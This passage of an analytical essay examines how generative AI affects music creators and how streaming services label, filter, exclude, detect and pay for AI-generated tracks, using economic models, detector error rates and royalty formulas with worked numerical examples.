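The general theorem is that, with enough creators and traffic, a generator reduces total human work by at most a constant factor. The researchers find this encouraging and describe the relationship as more symbiosis than conflict. But "constant" means only that the factor doesn't grow with the number of creators or the amount of traffic, so human work could still fall by 90%. The theorem also depends heavily on the generator learning from current human work. If every musician stopped recording, the generator in the model would produce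 nothing, while a real one would keep working with what it had already learned.

In a second version of the model, anyone can use the generator for free instead of working. This version has an equilibrium in which the creators with the highest costs switch to the generator and the most efficient keep working by hand. If the number of creators grows faster than traffic, the share who switch approaches 100%. Music may be moving in that direction, since the number of tracks is growing faster than the number of streams, but the number of tracks is a poor measure of the number of creators.

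There may also be no stable outcome when creators work on several topics. In one example, creator A switches to the generator, and B works less because the competition is tougher. The generator then has less to learn from, so A goes back to working by hand. B now switches, and the cycle starts again. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (2025) lets creators decide how much of their work to share with the generator. Musicians who can withhold their recordings are in a stronger position than those in the original model, who cannot stop the generator they compete with from using their work.

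### Why no one strictly prefers to record by hand

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models creators who differ in taste instead of efficiency. Each can make one item. Making it by hand costs c and gives it the creator's own style, while generating it is free but gives it a random style from the generator's range. An item earns more when its style is popular with listeners and few other items share it.

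Suppose 80% of listeners and creators prefer mainstream music and 20% prefer folk, while 95% of the generator's tracks are mainstream and 5% are folk. Each track earns the square root of the ratio between its style's share of listeners and that style's share of tracks. If every creator uses the generator, a folk track earns √(20/5), or 2, and a mainstream track earns √(80/95), or about 0.92. The average generated track earns about 0.97.

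If recording a folk song costs 1.1, a folk musician who records keeps 0.9. She would do better to generate, so all the music is generated. If recording costs 0.5, she keeps 1.5 and recording pays. But each folk song earns less as more folk musicians record. Musicians stop switching to recording when 23% of folk musicians record by hand and folk makes up about 9% of tracks. At that point, recording and generating both leave them with 0.97, so those who record would lose nothing by generating instead.

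In this sense, no creator strictly prefers manual work at equilibrium, though manual work need not disappear. The example also shows the second main result, that a generator whose range differs from listeners' tastes always distorts the mix. Folk fans are 20% of the audience but get 9% of the tracks. A bonus for items that earn above a certain amount can bring the mix closer to listeners' tastes, but never makes it match exactly.

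Both results assume that creators care only about money and listeners only about style. A musician whose enjoyment of recording outweighs its cost strictly prefers to record. Many musicians seem to be like this, since they keep releasing recordings that hardly anyone plays. The distortion result is more robust because it requires only that many people use a generator with the wrong mix of styles. A recommender could partly offset the distortion by recommending existing folk songs to folk fans, but it can't recommend songs that nobody made.

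### Why the middle may be squeezed out

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) places all content on a single quality scale. A generator can produce anything up to a cap at almost no cost. Human creators can exceed that cap, but their costs rise with quality.

As a simplified example, suppose a track earns 10 for each point of quality, the generator can't make tracks rated above 5, and recording costs 20. A generated track earns 50. A musician whose songs rate 6 would keep only 40 after recording costs, so she generates instead. One whose songs rate 8 keeps 60, so he still records. Nobody makes songs rated between 5 and 7, even though listeners would prefer a song rated 6 to a generated one. The model also has a bottom group of creators, who leave because they can't profit from either recording or generating.

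The gap depends on the cap, which rises as generators improve. At a cap of 7, the musician rated 8 would give up recording too. The gap also depends on better songs earning more. Streaming services don't charge more for better songs, so a better song earns more only if it gets more plays. A recommender that gives a song rated 6 many more plays than one rated 5 would keep more mid-rated musicians in business than one that treats the two songs as interchangeable.

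Zhang and Zhang add a harm to listeners that grows with the volume of generated content, for example because good music becomes harder to find. More generation always raises total welfare when this harm is small, but when it is large, welfare first rises and then falls. Since unheard tracks don't waste listeners' time, the harm in music probably depends much more on how many generated tracks listeners encounter than on how many are uploaded.

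In a simulation of 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers, the market collapses and then partly recovers as the surviving humans shift from technical skill to creative ideas. The researchers chose settings under which some but not all of the humans survive, so the result is not evidence that some musicians will survive in reality.

### Which ranking rules encourage good work

*Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) explains why average effort has to fall when plays bring in a fixed total reward and anyone can enter. If 1,000 creators share $1 million, the average creator can spend at most $1,000 on her work without losing money. If 100,000 creators share it, that limit drops to $10. As the number of creators grows without limit, average quality approaches zero.

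Whether newcomers enter depends on how the service rewards creators. If it gives fixed rewards to the top few ranks, existing work can be so good that a newcomer has no way to make a profit. But the proof assumes that the newcomer has the same costs as everyone else, which is no longer true of someone with a generator.

If rewards are proportional to quality, a newcomer enters when her first bit of quality costs less than it earns. Suppose the reward pool is worth 1 and the quality of existing work adds up to 5. New quality then earns about 0.2 per unit at first, so a musician whose first unit costs 0.3 stays out, while an uploader who pays 0.001 enters. Zhu and colleagues show that entry fees, paid back into the pool, can raise quality. Like fees for extra profiles, though, they might also deter an amateur with one good song.

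The quality of what listeners hear matters more to them than the average quality of all items. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) compares ranking rules on both measures. In its model, all creators have the same costs, and the service decides how much exposure goes to the best item, the second best and so on. Giving all exposure to the best item always maximises the quality that users see. If cost rises faster than quality, average quality is highest when every item except the worst gets an equal share.

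With three creators and a cost equal to the square of quality, their formulas give these results:

| Exposure for first, second and third place | Average quality | Quality listeners hear |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows an exposure guarantee of 20% for everyone, with the rest going to the winner. The guarantee halves the quality listeners hear, because creators get most of their exposure whether or not they make an effort. This loss is much larger than any that appears when the songs are fixed, and it is a good reason to make a guarantee conditional. For instance, a service could require that listeners finish a reasonable share of an artist's trial plays before she qualifies.

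Real musicians don't respond as strongly as the model assumes, since many would make an effort without any reward. Winner-takes-all is also less attractive than the table suggests. The model has one scale of quality and no differences in taste, so a single winner can please everybody. If one supplier could match the best quality at a tenth of the cost, everyone else might have no reason to try. Winner-takes-all can also be unstable. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, found that when an AI search engine credits only the most relevant source, publishers may keep changing their pages without settling. But stable rules did not always produce the highest welfare in their simulations.

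### When later listeners lose

These models suggest a long-run reason to give human musicians exposure even when generated tracks please listeners slightly more. For example, a service might have 100 slots a year. Listeners finish 78% of generated tracks and 75% of new human songs, and musicians stop recording unless they get 40 slots. A ranker that maximizes current satisfaction would give every slot to generated tracks, for 78 finished plays. Reserving 40 slots for musicians would yield 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 78 = 76.8 finished plays, or 1.2 fewer.

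The outcome in later years depends on whether the generator needs new human recordings to keep its music fresh. If it does, the share of its tracks that listeners finish falls by 6 percentage points each year without them, and listeners tire of old human recordings just as fast. If it doesn't, its music stays just as good without new recordings.

| Finished plays | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
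|---|---|---|---|---|
| All slots generated, new human work needed | 78 | 72 | 66 | 216 |
| All slots generated, new human work not needed | 78 | 78 | 78 | 234 |
| 40 slots reserved for musicians | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 230.4 |

When the recommender follows current satisfaction, listeners finish 14.4 fewer plays over three years in the first case and 3.6 more in the second, where only the musicians are worse off.

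More generally, let L be the yearly loss from reserving slots and d the yearly decline in finished plays without new human work. Over T years, reserving slots is better for listeners when:

d > 2L / (T − 1)

With L at 1.2, the decline has to exceed 1.2 points a year to justify reserving slots if the service plans for three years, but only about 0.27 points if it plans for ten. So even a weak dependence on human work can be enough if the service plans far enough ahead.

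Two further conditions have to hold. First, musicians must stop recording if they lose their recommendation slots. If enough people keep recording for pleasure, or live on income from concerts, generators will still have new music to learn from. Second, musicians must be slow to return. In the second year of the first case, listeners would finish more new human songs than generated tracks, but the ranker has no new human songs to choose. If musicians could return within weeks, the service could wait for the decline and then respond, but rebuilding skills and an audience probably takes years.

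The evidence that generators depend on new human work is mixed. Both Yao et al. and Chaimanowong cite research on model collapse, in which models get worse when they train on too much AI output. A company can avoid this by keeping its old human recordings in the training data, so collapse doesn't prove that it needs new ones. The company might also learn what listeners want from their skips and likes. New human work seems most necessary for styles that don't exist yet and for listeners who care that a person made the music.

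A single service also has little reason to act alone on this argument. Generators can learn from songs regardless of which service helped get them made, so a company with a tenth of the market would bear the whole burden of reserving slots while most of the benefit went to its rivals' listeners. If the argument is right, it supports an industry agreement or a public rule more than voluntary restraint.

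### What has happened so far

Mass entry is the prediction that best fits the evidence. Deezer's daily count of fully generated tracks rose about ninefold between January 2025 and October 2026, and by then the company had excluded more than 42 million such tracks from its recommendations, according to Wendel.

Upload counts do not show the predicted fall in human work. Deezer received about as many tracks per day that it did not detect as generated in June 2026 as in January 2025. Musicians usually release a song on many services at once, so this is some evidence about the whole market, even though Deezer protects them from competition in its recommendations. But the number of uploads doesn't measure how much work went into each track. Some musicians may already be generating parts of their songs, and some generated tracks may escape detection. In electronic dance music, producers have publicly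 accused others of passing off tracks made with Suno as their own, as 久遠 (2026) reports in *AI生成音楽が新規アップロードの50%超え、Deezerが摘発強化 EDM界では告発文化も拡大*.

Listening has changed much less than supply, and generated tracks still get only a tiny share of streams on Deezer. This doesn't contradict the models, because they assume that generated work competes on equal terms, and Deezer claims to filter out 99.9% of it, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). A service that recommended generated tracks whenever listeners finished them would test the models much better.

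Evidence about earnings is even thinner. In a 2026 study outside music, cited by Chaimanowong, Kim, Jin and Lee found that generative AI reduced the attention creators got from viewers, especially creators who didn't use it, while some who did use it cut their production costs. This fits the prediction that people who keep working by hand face stronger competition. However, attention is not the same as income, and creators who adopt AI may differ from the others in ways that also affect their audience.

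The squeeze on middle-quality work would be easier to check. Recordings with between one million and 50 million plays drew about half of all listening in 2025. If middle-quality work is disappearing, human recordings in this range should get a smaller share of listening over the next few years, while the biggest stars keep theirs. Popularity only roughly tracks quality, but a large shift would still be easy to see.

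### The forecast of a 25% loss

CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators, and the consultancy PMP Strategy forecast a much larger effect on earnings. According to 久遠, they estimate that about 25% of creators' revenue, or up to €4 billion, is at risk by 2028. These figures imply total revenue of about €16 billion. CISAC has an interest in a high estimate because it strengthens its members' case for payment from AI companies. Also, €4 billion is the top of a range, and revenue "at risk" is not necessarily revenue that creators will probably lose.

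Any forecast of this kind has to assume how much generated music people will play and how far those plays will reduce creators' income. When a royalty pool is divided by share of plays, human recordings' share is about the same whether generated plays replace human ones or add to them. If generated plays replace ten of every 100 human plays, human recordings keep 90% of the pool, and if listeners add ten generated plays to their 100 human ones, human recordings keep 91%.

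Generated tracks have at most a 3% share on Deezer, so their share would have to grow at least eightfold in about two years. That is a large increase but a possible one, because Deezer's policy holds the share down and other services may recommend generated tracks freely. Creators also earn money outside streaming, for example from background music for advertisements. An advertiser who needs 30 seconds of cheerful piano may switch to a generator much sooner than a fan would. A loss of 25% could therefore come from a modest loss in streaming and a very large one elsewhere.

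Wendel reports that 69% of respondents in the 2026 Ipsos survey said fully generated music threatens the livelihoods of current and future artists, but the survey measured opinion, not lost income. Royalty societies could provide better evidence by publishing what they pay human creators each year, with streaming listed separately from advertising and film. If streaming payments per creator are still steady at the end of 2027, a 25% loss by 2028 would have to come almost entirely from other sources.

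## Deciding how to recommend generated tracks

Several large streaming services now keep generated tracks from competing with other music on equal terms. A service's options, from mildest to strictest, are to treat generated tracks like any others, label them, let listeners filter them out, recommend them only to people who opt in, keep them out of recommendations, or remove them.

### Equal treatment, labels and filters

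Treating generated tracks the same as other tracks suits the people who upload them and listeners who care only about the sound. Musicians lose the most, because someone with a generator can upload far more tracks than they can. If Deezer gave every new track 100 trial plays, the roughly 90,000 generated tracks it receives each day would get 9 million plays, about as many as all other new music combined. Dividing trial plays among people instead of tracks would remove most of the advantage of uploading more tracks.

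A label tells listeners what they are hearing without directly changing the ranking. On 14 October 2026, YouTube Music began labelling songs "primarily" created by generative AI (McNeal, 2026, *Hate AI songs?*). A song whose composition and vocals both came from a model would qualify. The label appears on the player page, so people listening through a speaker won't see it. It may still affect what they hear, because if other people skip labelled songs more often, the ranker will learn to play those songs less, perhaps even to listeners who don't mind them.

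Apple Music relies mainly on its suppliers to identify AI-generated tracks. An August 2026 email requires record labels and distributors to tag anything in which AI created "a material portion" of the content (Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*). The tags had been optional since March, and Apple promised to show them to listeners later in 2026. According to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*, Apple has also built a tool that identifies which model made a track. Apple could use it to check what suppliers declare.

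Filters let listeners who object to generated music avoid it, and uploaders lose only an audience that didn't want their tracks. Tidal already offers a filter (Ortiz, *YouTube Music Needs This One Key Tidal Feature*, 2026), and YouTube is developing one (ROMBO Magazine, *YouTube Starts Labelling AI-Generated Music, With a Listener Filter Still to Come*, 2026). Deezer's planned filter will hide both generated tracks and, in Wendel's words, "the related artists". If that means whole profiles, a musician with one generated album and five recorded ones could disappear from the search results of everyone who turns the filter on.

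### Opting in, exclusion and removal

Under an opt-in rule, generated tracks reach only the people who ask for them. This protects musicians' recommendation slots better than a filter does, because most people never change a setting. It hurts uploaders, as well as listeners who would have enjoyed the tracks but never find the setting.

Spotify has a narrow version of this rule. In August 2026, it announced that it would leave AI personas out of its editorial and algorithmic recommendations by default, except for listeners who follow them. But listeners have to find a persona without those recommendations before they can follow it. A general setting to include AI personas would serve curious listeners better.

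Since 2025, Deezer has kept generated tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and its editors' playlists, though listeners can still search for and play them. Spotify similarly excludes what it calls slop and spam. Its filter targets mass uploads, duplicates with altered details, and tracks just over the 30 seconds needed to earn a royalty, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* (September 2025).

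In October 2026, Spotify reported that it had kept more than 50 million tracks out of recommendations. McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, says it excluded them over the past year, while Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, says it did so in 2026 alone. Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, points out that Spotify has not necessarily deleted these tracks. AI did not necessarily make all of them either, since people were uploading spam long before song generators existed.

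Spotify also reported removing more than 75 million tracks for "serious or repeated violations of our rules" (Paul, 2026, *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*). Music Business Worldwide had reported the same figure a year earlier, so the removals may not be new.

In July 2026, Deezer announced that it will remove generated tracks that uploaders use for streaming fraud, and generated tracks that nobody has played for at least six months. Removing fraudulent tracks harms few honest people. The six-month rule is harsh on honest uploaders with no following elsewhere, who may well go six months without a play because Deezer doesn't recommend generated tracks. Uploaders can also easily evade the rule by playing each track once every few months.

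Bandcamp, where fans buy music from artists, has gone furthest, announcing a ban in January 2026 on music that AI generates wholly or in substantial part. A ban lets the store make a simple promise to buyers and gives musicians the most protection. But people who like generated music have to shop elsewhere, and an artist whose work is mistaken for AI-generated music loses her place in the store as well as her recommendations.

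### What each service counts as AI

These rules cover quite different things, so a song can fall under one service's rule and outside another's.

| Service | What the rule covers | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Fully generated audio | Labels it, doesn't recommend it, removes some of it |
| Spotify, persona rule | Realistic artist identities that represent no real person | Adds a badge and doesn't recommend them by default |
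| Spotify, spam rule | "Slop" and "spam" | Doesn't recommend it |
| Apple Music | Content with a material portion made by AI | Requires tags, with visible labels due in 2026 |
| YouTube Music | Songs primarily made by AI | Labels them, with a filter in development |
| Tidal | Almost completely generated music | Labels it, offers a filter and pays no royalties |
| Bandcamp | Music made wholly or substantially by AI | Bans it |

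Spotify's persona rule depends on who the artist appears to be rather than how the music was made. A woman who posts music she generated from prompts under her own name and photograph is not an AI persona. A guitarist who plays every note himself but presents a realistic generated face could count as one, and Spotify could stop recommending his music. Someone who posts generated piano music with a picture of a lake may also escape the rule, because Spotify's reviewers look for photorealistic identities, but the spam filter may still catch her.

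Spotify gives two reasons for judging identity. Listeners have complained about discovering that a seemingly human artist was generated, and Spotify thinks it can tell whether a profile represents a real person more clearly than it can sort songs by how much AI went into them. Both are good reasons for a badge, but they don't justify exclusion, because the badge already ends the deception. Spotify justifies exclusion by saying that its programming focuses on "authentic artists building careers in music". But the guitarist is building a career in music, and the woman with the prompts may not be, so the rule can exclude somebody it is supposed to favour.

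Spotify is also starting its reviews with artists above certain audience thresholds. This makes sense when reviewers have limited time, but it lets uploaders avoid review by splitting their audience across several profiles. If the threshold were 10,000 monthly listeners, Spotify would review one persona with 100,000 but not 20 personas with 5,000 each.

In July 2026, according to Alston, record industry trade bodies and unions proposed a common standard with voluntary labels for "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted" recordings. To count as AI-assisted, a recording must have people performing its lead vocals and primary instruments. A recording by a real singer with a generated band would therefore not qualify, although she performs half of what listeners hear. Apple's rule would also require a tag for her song, while Deezer's rule is for fully generated music and shouldn't apply to it.

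### What low listening figures can show

Generated tracks draw 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If both figures apply at the same time, at least 15% of streams of generated tracks are genuine, or at least 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams on the service. This calculation is rough because it combines a June 2026 figure for the share of streams with a maximum fraud rate from the year before.

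Deezer says 8% of streams across its whole catalogue were fraudulent in 2025. Combined with the earlier figures, this implies that a stream of a generated track was roughly 12 to 15 times as likely to be fraudulent as a stream of any other track. But generated tracks accounted for only between a tenth and a third of all fraudulent streams (0.85 to 2.55 of the 8 percentage points), so keeping them out of recommendations would leave most streaming fraud in place.

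None of this shows what listeners would choose. Deezer attributes the low share to its own policy, which "drastically" limits how many people come across these tracks, so the share is weak evidence of how many listeners would like them.

In April 2026, an Apple Music executive said that fully generated music drew less than 0.5% of listening, despite its large share of uploads. In May, Apple wrote to the industry that AI music drew significantly less than 1% of plays and that the company was not banning such music, as reported in 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*. These figures are less informative than they seem because Apple gave them without explaining how its recommender treats generated tracks.

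Comparing generated tracks' share of listening with their share of uploads is also unfair to them, because new music by unknown artists gets few plays whoever makes it. Suppose human beginners upload as many tracks as generators do, and generated tracks get 0.5% of listening. If the beginners' tracks get 5%, that suggests people avoid generated tracks or never hear about them. If the beginners' tracks get 0.6%, there is little difference to explain.

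Spotify does claim to have evidence about taste. It looked at tracks that listeners "were skipping, ignoring, or telling us they didn't want to hear" and found that these were consistently slop or spam. But Paul reports that Spotify uses listener engagement and feedback, among other signals, to filter its recommendations. If skips help decide what counts as slop, people are bound to skip slop more often. The finding also covers only music that listeners rejected, and nearly all of that music could be generated even if listeners enjoyed most generated tracks.

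A service could give 1,000 generated tracks and 1,000 tracks by human newcomers the same number of trial plays, label which are generated, and play them only to listeners who haven't objected to generated music. It could then compare how many people finish the tracks and how many come back for another by the same artist.

### How often a detector is wrong

Most music generators produce a compressed version of a song, then expand it into sound with a decoder. The decoder leaves faint, regular traces at high frequencies, which people usually can't hear but software can find. Because the traces depend on the generator's design, Deezer's detector can often identify which model made a track.

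Deezer reports that its detector may miss about 2 in every 1,000 generated tracks and wrongly flag fewer than 1 in every 10,000 human ones. With 90,000 tracks of each kind a day, it would miss about 180 generated tracks and wrongly flag fewer than 9 human ones. At that rate, false alarms can explain very little of Deezer's finding that nearly 57% of new subscribers arrived with at least one generated track.

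Nine errors a day is low, but it adds up to almost 3,300 a year. Scanning older music adds more, since a search through 100 million human recordings could wrongly flag up to 10,000. Deezer seems to find generated tracks among older uploads. It detected 13.4 million in 2025 and more than 42 million in total by August 2026. The 2026 detections average about 118,000 a day, well above the number of generated tracks arriving each day.

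Wrongly flagging a song as generated does the most harm to unknown musicians. A star's fans will search for the song anyway, and somebody will complain about the error. But when the recommender stops playing a beginner's song, nobody hears it, and after six months Deezer may delete it as an unplayed generated track.

To reduce errors, Deezer applies its label to albums instead of single tracks. If errors were independent, the chance of two false alarms on a ten-track album would be about 1 in 2 million. But songs on the same album often share instruments and effects, so if the detector is wrong about one song, it may be wrong about the others for the same reason. Many of these releases also have few tracks to cross-check. Deezer has labelled about 14 million albums and detected about 42 million generated tracks, or roughly three per album.

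The stated rates probably also assume that nobody is trying to fool the detector. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2026) reports that published detectors do much worse when somebody changes the pitch, speed or sample rate of a recording. If a tenth of uploaders altered their audio and the detector missed half of their tracks, it would miss about 4,500 generated tracks a day instead of 180, and these would come from the people trying hardest to get around the rule.

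### Why partly generated songs are harder

Music software can now generate single layers of a song, called stems, such as the vocals or the drums. A producer might sing over a generated band, or put a generated voice over her own playing. Rigaud and colleagues, all at Deezer, tested how a detector trained on fully human and fully generated music classifies such hybrids.

No collection of realistic hybrids existed, so they made their own from 150 songs with separate recordings of the vocals and the accompaniment. They passed one layer or both through a neural audio codec, a compression program whose decoder leaves traces like a generator's, then mixed the layers at five different volumes. The detector correctly classified every song in which both layers were real or both were processed. This table shows how often it judged a hybrid to be fully generated:

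| Volume of the generated layer | Generated vocals, real accompaniment | Real vocals, generated accompaniment |
|---|---|---|
| 12 decibels quieter | 12% | 97% |
| Unchanged | 55% | 99% |
| 12 decibels louder | 89% | 100% |

The detector looks for traces of generation at high frequencies, where drums and cymbals usually drown out the voice. As a result, it almost always flagged tracks with a real singer and a generated band as generated, but missed nearly half of those with a generated singer and a real band. Many listeners would want roughly the opposite if they care most about whether the singer is real.

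Separating the layers with software before testing them doesn't solve this, because traces from one layer leak into the other. In a test of this approach, the detector labeled real vocals as generated 94.7% of the time when the accompaniment was generated.

A method that kept the song whole did better. For each two-second piece, it compared how generated the mixture sounded with how loud each layer was in 16 frequency bands. If the mixture sounds generated when the singer is loudest, her voice is probably generated. If it sounds real when only the band is playing, the band is probably real. Averaging over the song cut the error for real vocals from 94.7% to 26.2%.

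That is a large improvement, but a service that relied on this method would still wrongly label about one in four of these singers' voices as fake. The true rate could be higher because the separation software was trained on the same songs, the songs had only two layers, and a codec stood in for a commercial generator.

Deezer's error rates apply to fully human and fully generated music, not to hybrids. If 5% of the other 90,000 tracks uploaded each day combined a real singer with a generated accompaniment, there would be 4,500 hybrids a day. If Deezer's working detector behaved like the one in the experiment, it would label about 4,440 of them as fully generated, along with at most nine fully human tracks. A service that wants to exclude only fully generated music therefore can't safely rely on a whole-song detector alone.

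### What appeals need

Rigaud and colleagues recommend that artists have some recourse, especially when a detector could cost them money. The simplest approach is to accept the artist's word, as YouTube does with AI labels on videos. According to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*, creators can correct a label they consider wrong, unless the video was made with YouTube's own AI tools or the file's embedded record of origin shows that AI generated it completely. This works for labels, but if an artist's word could also lift an exclusion from recommendations, bulk uploaders would claim errors too.

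Spotify notifies artists when its reviewers add an AI persona badge and lets them disclose or appeal. Notice matters because an unknown artist whose plays stay at zero can't otherwise tell whether the service has excluded her or nobody likes her songs. A useful notice would identify the track and the part of it that caused the decision. The new method's local scores could help identify that part, for example by showing that only the chorus sounds generated.

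The artist then needs a realistic way to prove her case. She could submit the separate recordings for each part of the song, early takes with mistakes, or a video of herself playing. None of this is conclusive, since generators can produce separate parts too, but faking all of it for 10,000 tracks would take far more work than generating them. Someone other than the original reviewer should examine the evidence, because running the same detector again would repeat its mistake.

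A successful appeal should also make up for the plays the song lost. If an artist wins after her song has gone two months without early plays, removing the label may change nothing. The service could give the song the trial plays it missed.

Bulk uploaders will also appeal, and one who contests 10,000 decisions could block the queue for everyone else. Limiting each verified person to a few open appeals would prevent this and would hardly affect a musician with one disputed single. Spotify also plans to let listeners report suspected personas, which rivals or hostile fans could abuse. A report should therefore lead to a review, and the service should keep recommending the artist until the review ends.

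### Whether exclusion overrides listeners' taste

A recommender is useful mainly because it finds music that people would like but don't know about. People can't search for songs they've never heard of, so leaving a track out of recommendations hides it from most of the people who might enjoy it. Fewer than half of streaming users said they wanted to filter out generated music, so excluding it for everyone is hard to defend as a way of giving listeners what they want.

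Defenders of excluding generated tracks can rightly reply that services have always chosen what to promote, and that a track left out of recommendations is still available. But a service normally leaves a song out because it expects the listener to enjoy something else more. This policy would leave out a generated track even when the service expects her to enjoy it most.

Fraud is a better reason for caution. Suppose a generated track gets 100 plays, 85 from bots that always finish it and 15 from people, who finish it six times. The measured completion rate would be 91%, but the rate among people would be 40%. However, Deezer can report how much fraud it finds only because it can identify fraudulent streams, and a service that can identify them can also delete them before the ranker learns from them. Fraud justifies excluding the uploaders who commit it and limiting trial plays for unverified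 accounts, but not excluding someone whose listeners are all real.

Musicians' claim to a fair chance of finding an audience is a stronger reason to exclude generated music, but it doesn't justify permanently withholding that music from a listener who has heard both human and generated tracks and prefers the generated ones. Only the long-run argument could justify that, and only if generators need new human work.

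Excluding generated tracks by default and letting listeners opt in seems to meet most of these concerns. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 listeners opted in and generated tracks then took 30% of their slots. Musicians would lose 6% of all slots, compared with 30% if the service recommended generated tracks to everyone at that rate, and listeners who wanted generated tracks would still get them. Asking each listener once would keep people from missing the choice. A service that can't yet tell honest uploaders from fraudulent ones has a fair reason to delay offering this setting, though that reason weakens as its checks improve.

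### Whether exclusion punishes honesty and obscurity

Rules that depend on disclosure can penalise the people who follow them. AI Musicpreneur, a blog for musicians who use AI, warns that honest creators risk losing recommendations by reporting too much AI use while others ignore the requirement. It also complains that Apple's phrase "material portion" is vague, since a musician may not know whether it covers AI mastering or a generated drum loop. Musicians who use AI have an interest in lenient rules, but the incentive the blog describes is real.

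Suppose disclosing AI costs a song all its recommended plays. Hiding it keeps B plays if the service doesn't notice. With probability p, the service does notice and imposes a penalty worth F plays on the artist's other songs. She gains from hiding when:

(1 − p)B > pF

If B is 10,000 and the service catches 99.8% of offenders, a penalty of about 20 plays makes honesty the better choice. If it catches only half, as with generated vocals over a real band, the penalty has to reach 10,000 plays. A penalty that large would be cruel to anyone wrongly accused, and mistakes are most common with these partly generated songs. A service will therefore get more honest information about partial AI use if disclosing it never lowers a song's ranking.

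Spotify mostly follows this principle for AI-assisted music. Artists can add credits that explain how they used AI, and Spotify receives tens of thousands of these a day. Houghton writes that musicians who use AI as a tool can also keep their verified status. Uploaders of personas still have a reason not to disclose them, because disclosure leads to exclusion and earns only a note on the badge that the uploader was open about it. Spotify seems to expect this, since it adds badges to undisclosed personas itself.

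A different risk is that a service will mistake real artists without a public presence for fake ones. To check whether an artist is real, it may look for concerts, press coverage and social media accounts. A teenager recording in her bedroom may lack these, as may someone too ill to tour or a singer hiding her face from a violent former partner. Bulk uploaders can also fake some of this evidence by generating photographs and posts for any number of invented artists.

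Spotify has verified about 300,000 artists and says they represent more than 99% of the artists its listeners actively search for. But people search for artists they already know, so the verified group could still leave out most of the newcomers who depend on recommendations. A ranker that favoured verified profiles would add to the advantage known artists already have.

A private identity check avoids much of this harm. The singer in hiding could prove to her distributor that she is a real person, and the distributor could pass on only that fact and a consistent identifier. Her listeners would see a stage name and a drawing, and the recommender would treat her like any other new artist.

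## Paying creators and checking the platform's own interest

A new singer can pass an identity check, get 800 recommended plays of a song in a year and still earn nothing from them, because Spotify pays royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the past year. Her income depends on both the ranking, which determines how often people hear the song, and the royalty rule, which determines what each play is worth. Guaranteeing her 800 plays would help her find listeners, but those plays wouldn't earn royalties by themselves.

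Recommendations also affect what other artists earn, because all plays draw on one royalty pool. Gierens (2026), in *Weighted Pro-Rata*, attributes 40% of Spotify's streams to playlists and other programmed listening, and these plays earn the same rate as plays of songs that listeners look up themselves.

### Three ways to divide the same money

Most services pay pro rata, which means in proportion to total plays:

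payment to artist i = P × tᵢ / t, where P is the royalty pool, tᵢ is the artist's plays and t is all plays on the service.

User-centric payment divides each subscriber's money only among the artists she played:

payment to artist i = Σⱼ pⱼ × tᵢⱼ / tⱼ, where pⱼ is what listener j's subscription adds to the pool, tᵢⱼ is her plays of artist i and tⱼ is all her plays.

Deezer introduced a third scheme, called artist-centric, in 2023. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2025), in *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms*, list its main rules. Plays count double for artists with more than 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 listeners. Plays that a listener chose count for more than plays an algorithm chose, and no listener counts for more than 1,000 plays. Music Business Worldwide calculates that the two boosts together can give an artist four times the royalty per stream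 of one with fewer than 500 monthly listeners. As a formula:

payment to artist i = P × sᵢ / s, where sᵢ = Σⱼ a × b × c × tᵢⱼ and s is the total for all artists.

Here a is 2 if the listener chose the plays and 1 if the service did, and b is 2 for artists who pass the audience threshold and 1 for the rest. The value of c is 1 for a listener with up to 1,000 plays, and 1,000 divided by her number of plays if she has more. Deezer does not explain how it applies the 1,000-play limit, so c is based on Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero's suggestion of shrinking all of a heavy listener's plays in proportion.

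Suppose two subscribers each pay $10 a month, and $7 of each payment goes into the pool. Ana plays 900 tracks. She picks 300 by A, an established artist, and the service picks 600 by G, who uploads generated background music. Ben plays 100 tracks and picks them all himself, 20 by A and 80 by B, an emerging folk singer.

| Rule | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | $4.48 | $1.12 | $8.40 |
| User-centric | $3.73 | $5.60 | $4.67 |
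| Artist-centric, A and B pass the threshold | $8.15 | $2.04 | $3.82 |
| Artist-centric, only A passes | $8.78 | $1.10 | $4.12 |
| Pro rata, no royalties for G | $11.20 | $2.80 | $0 |

Under pro rata payment, G gets 60% of the money, including most of Ben's, although Ben never played a generated track. User-centric payment gives B five times as much as pro rata payment does, because her fan plays little else. Not every small artist would gain from it, since a singer whose few fans leave music on all day would earn less. The artist-centric scheme reduces G's income the most. It nearly doubles B's income if she passes the threshold, but if she falls short with 499 listeners, she earns slightly less than under pro rata payment.

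The payment rule also affects how much a recommendation is worth to an artist. Under user-centric payment, each song Ben plays earns 7 cents, while each song Ana plays earns less than one cent. A service could therefore give emerging artists a fifth of all slots and still pay them very little, if most of those slots were in recommendations to heavy listeners like Ana.

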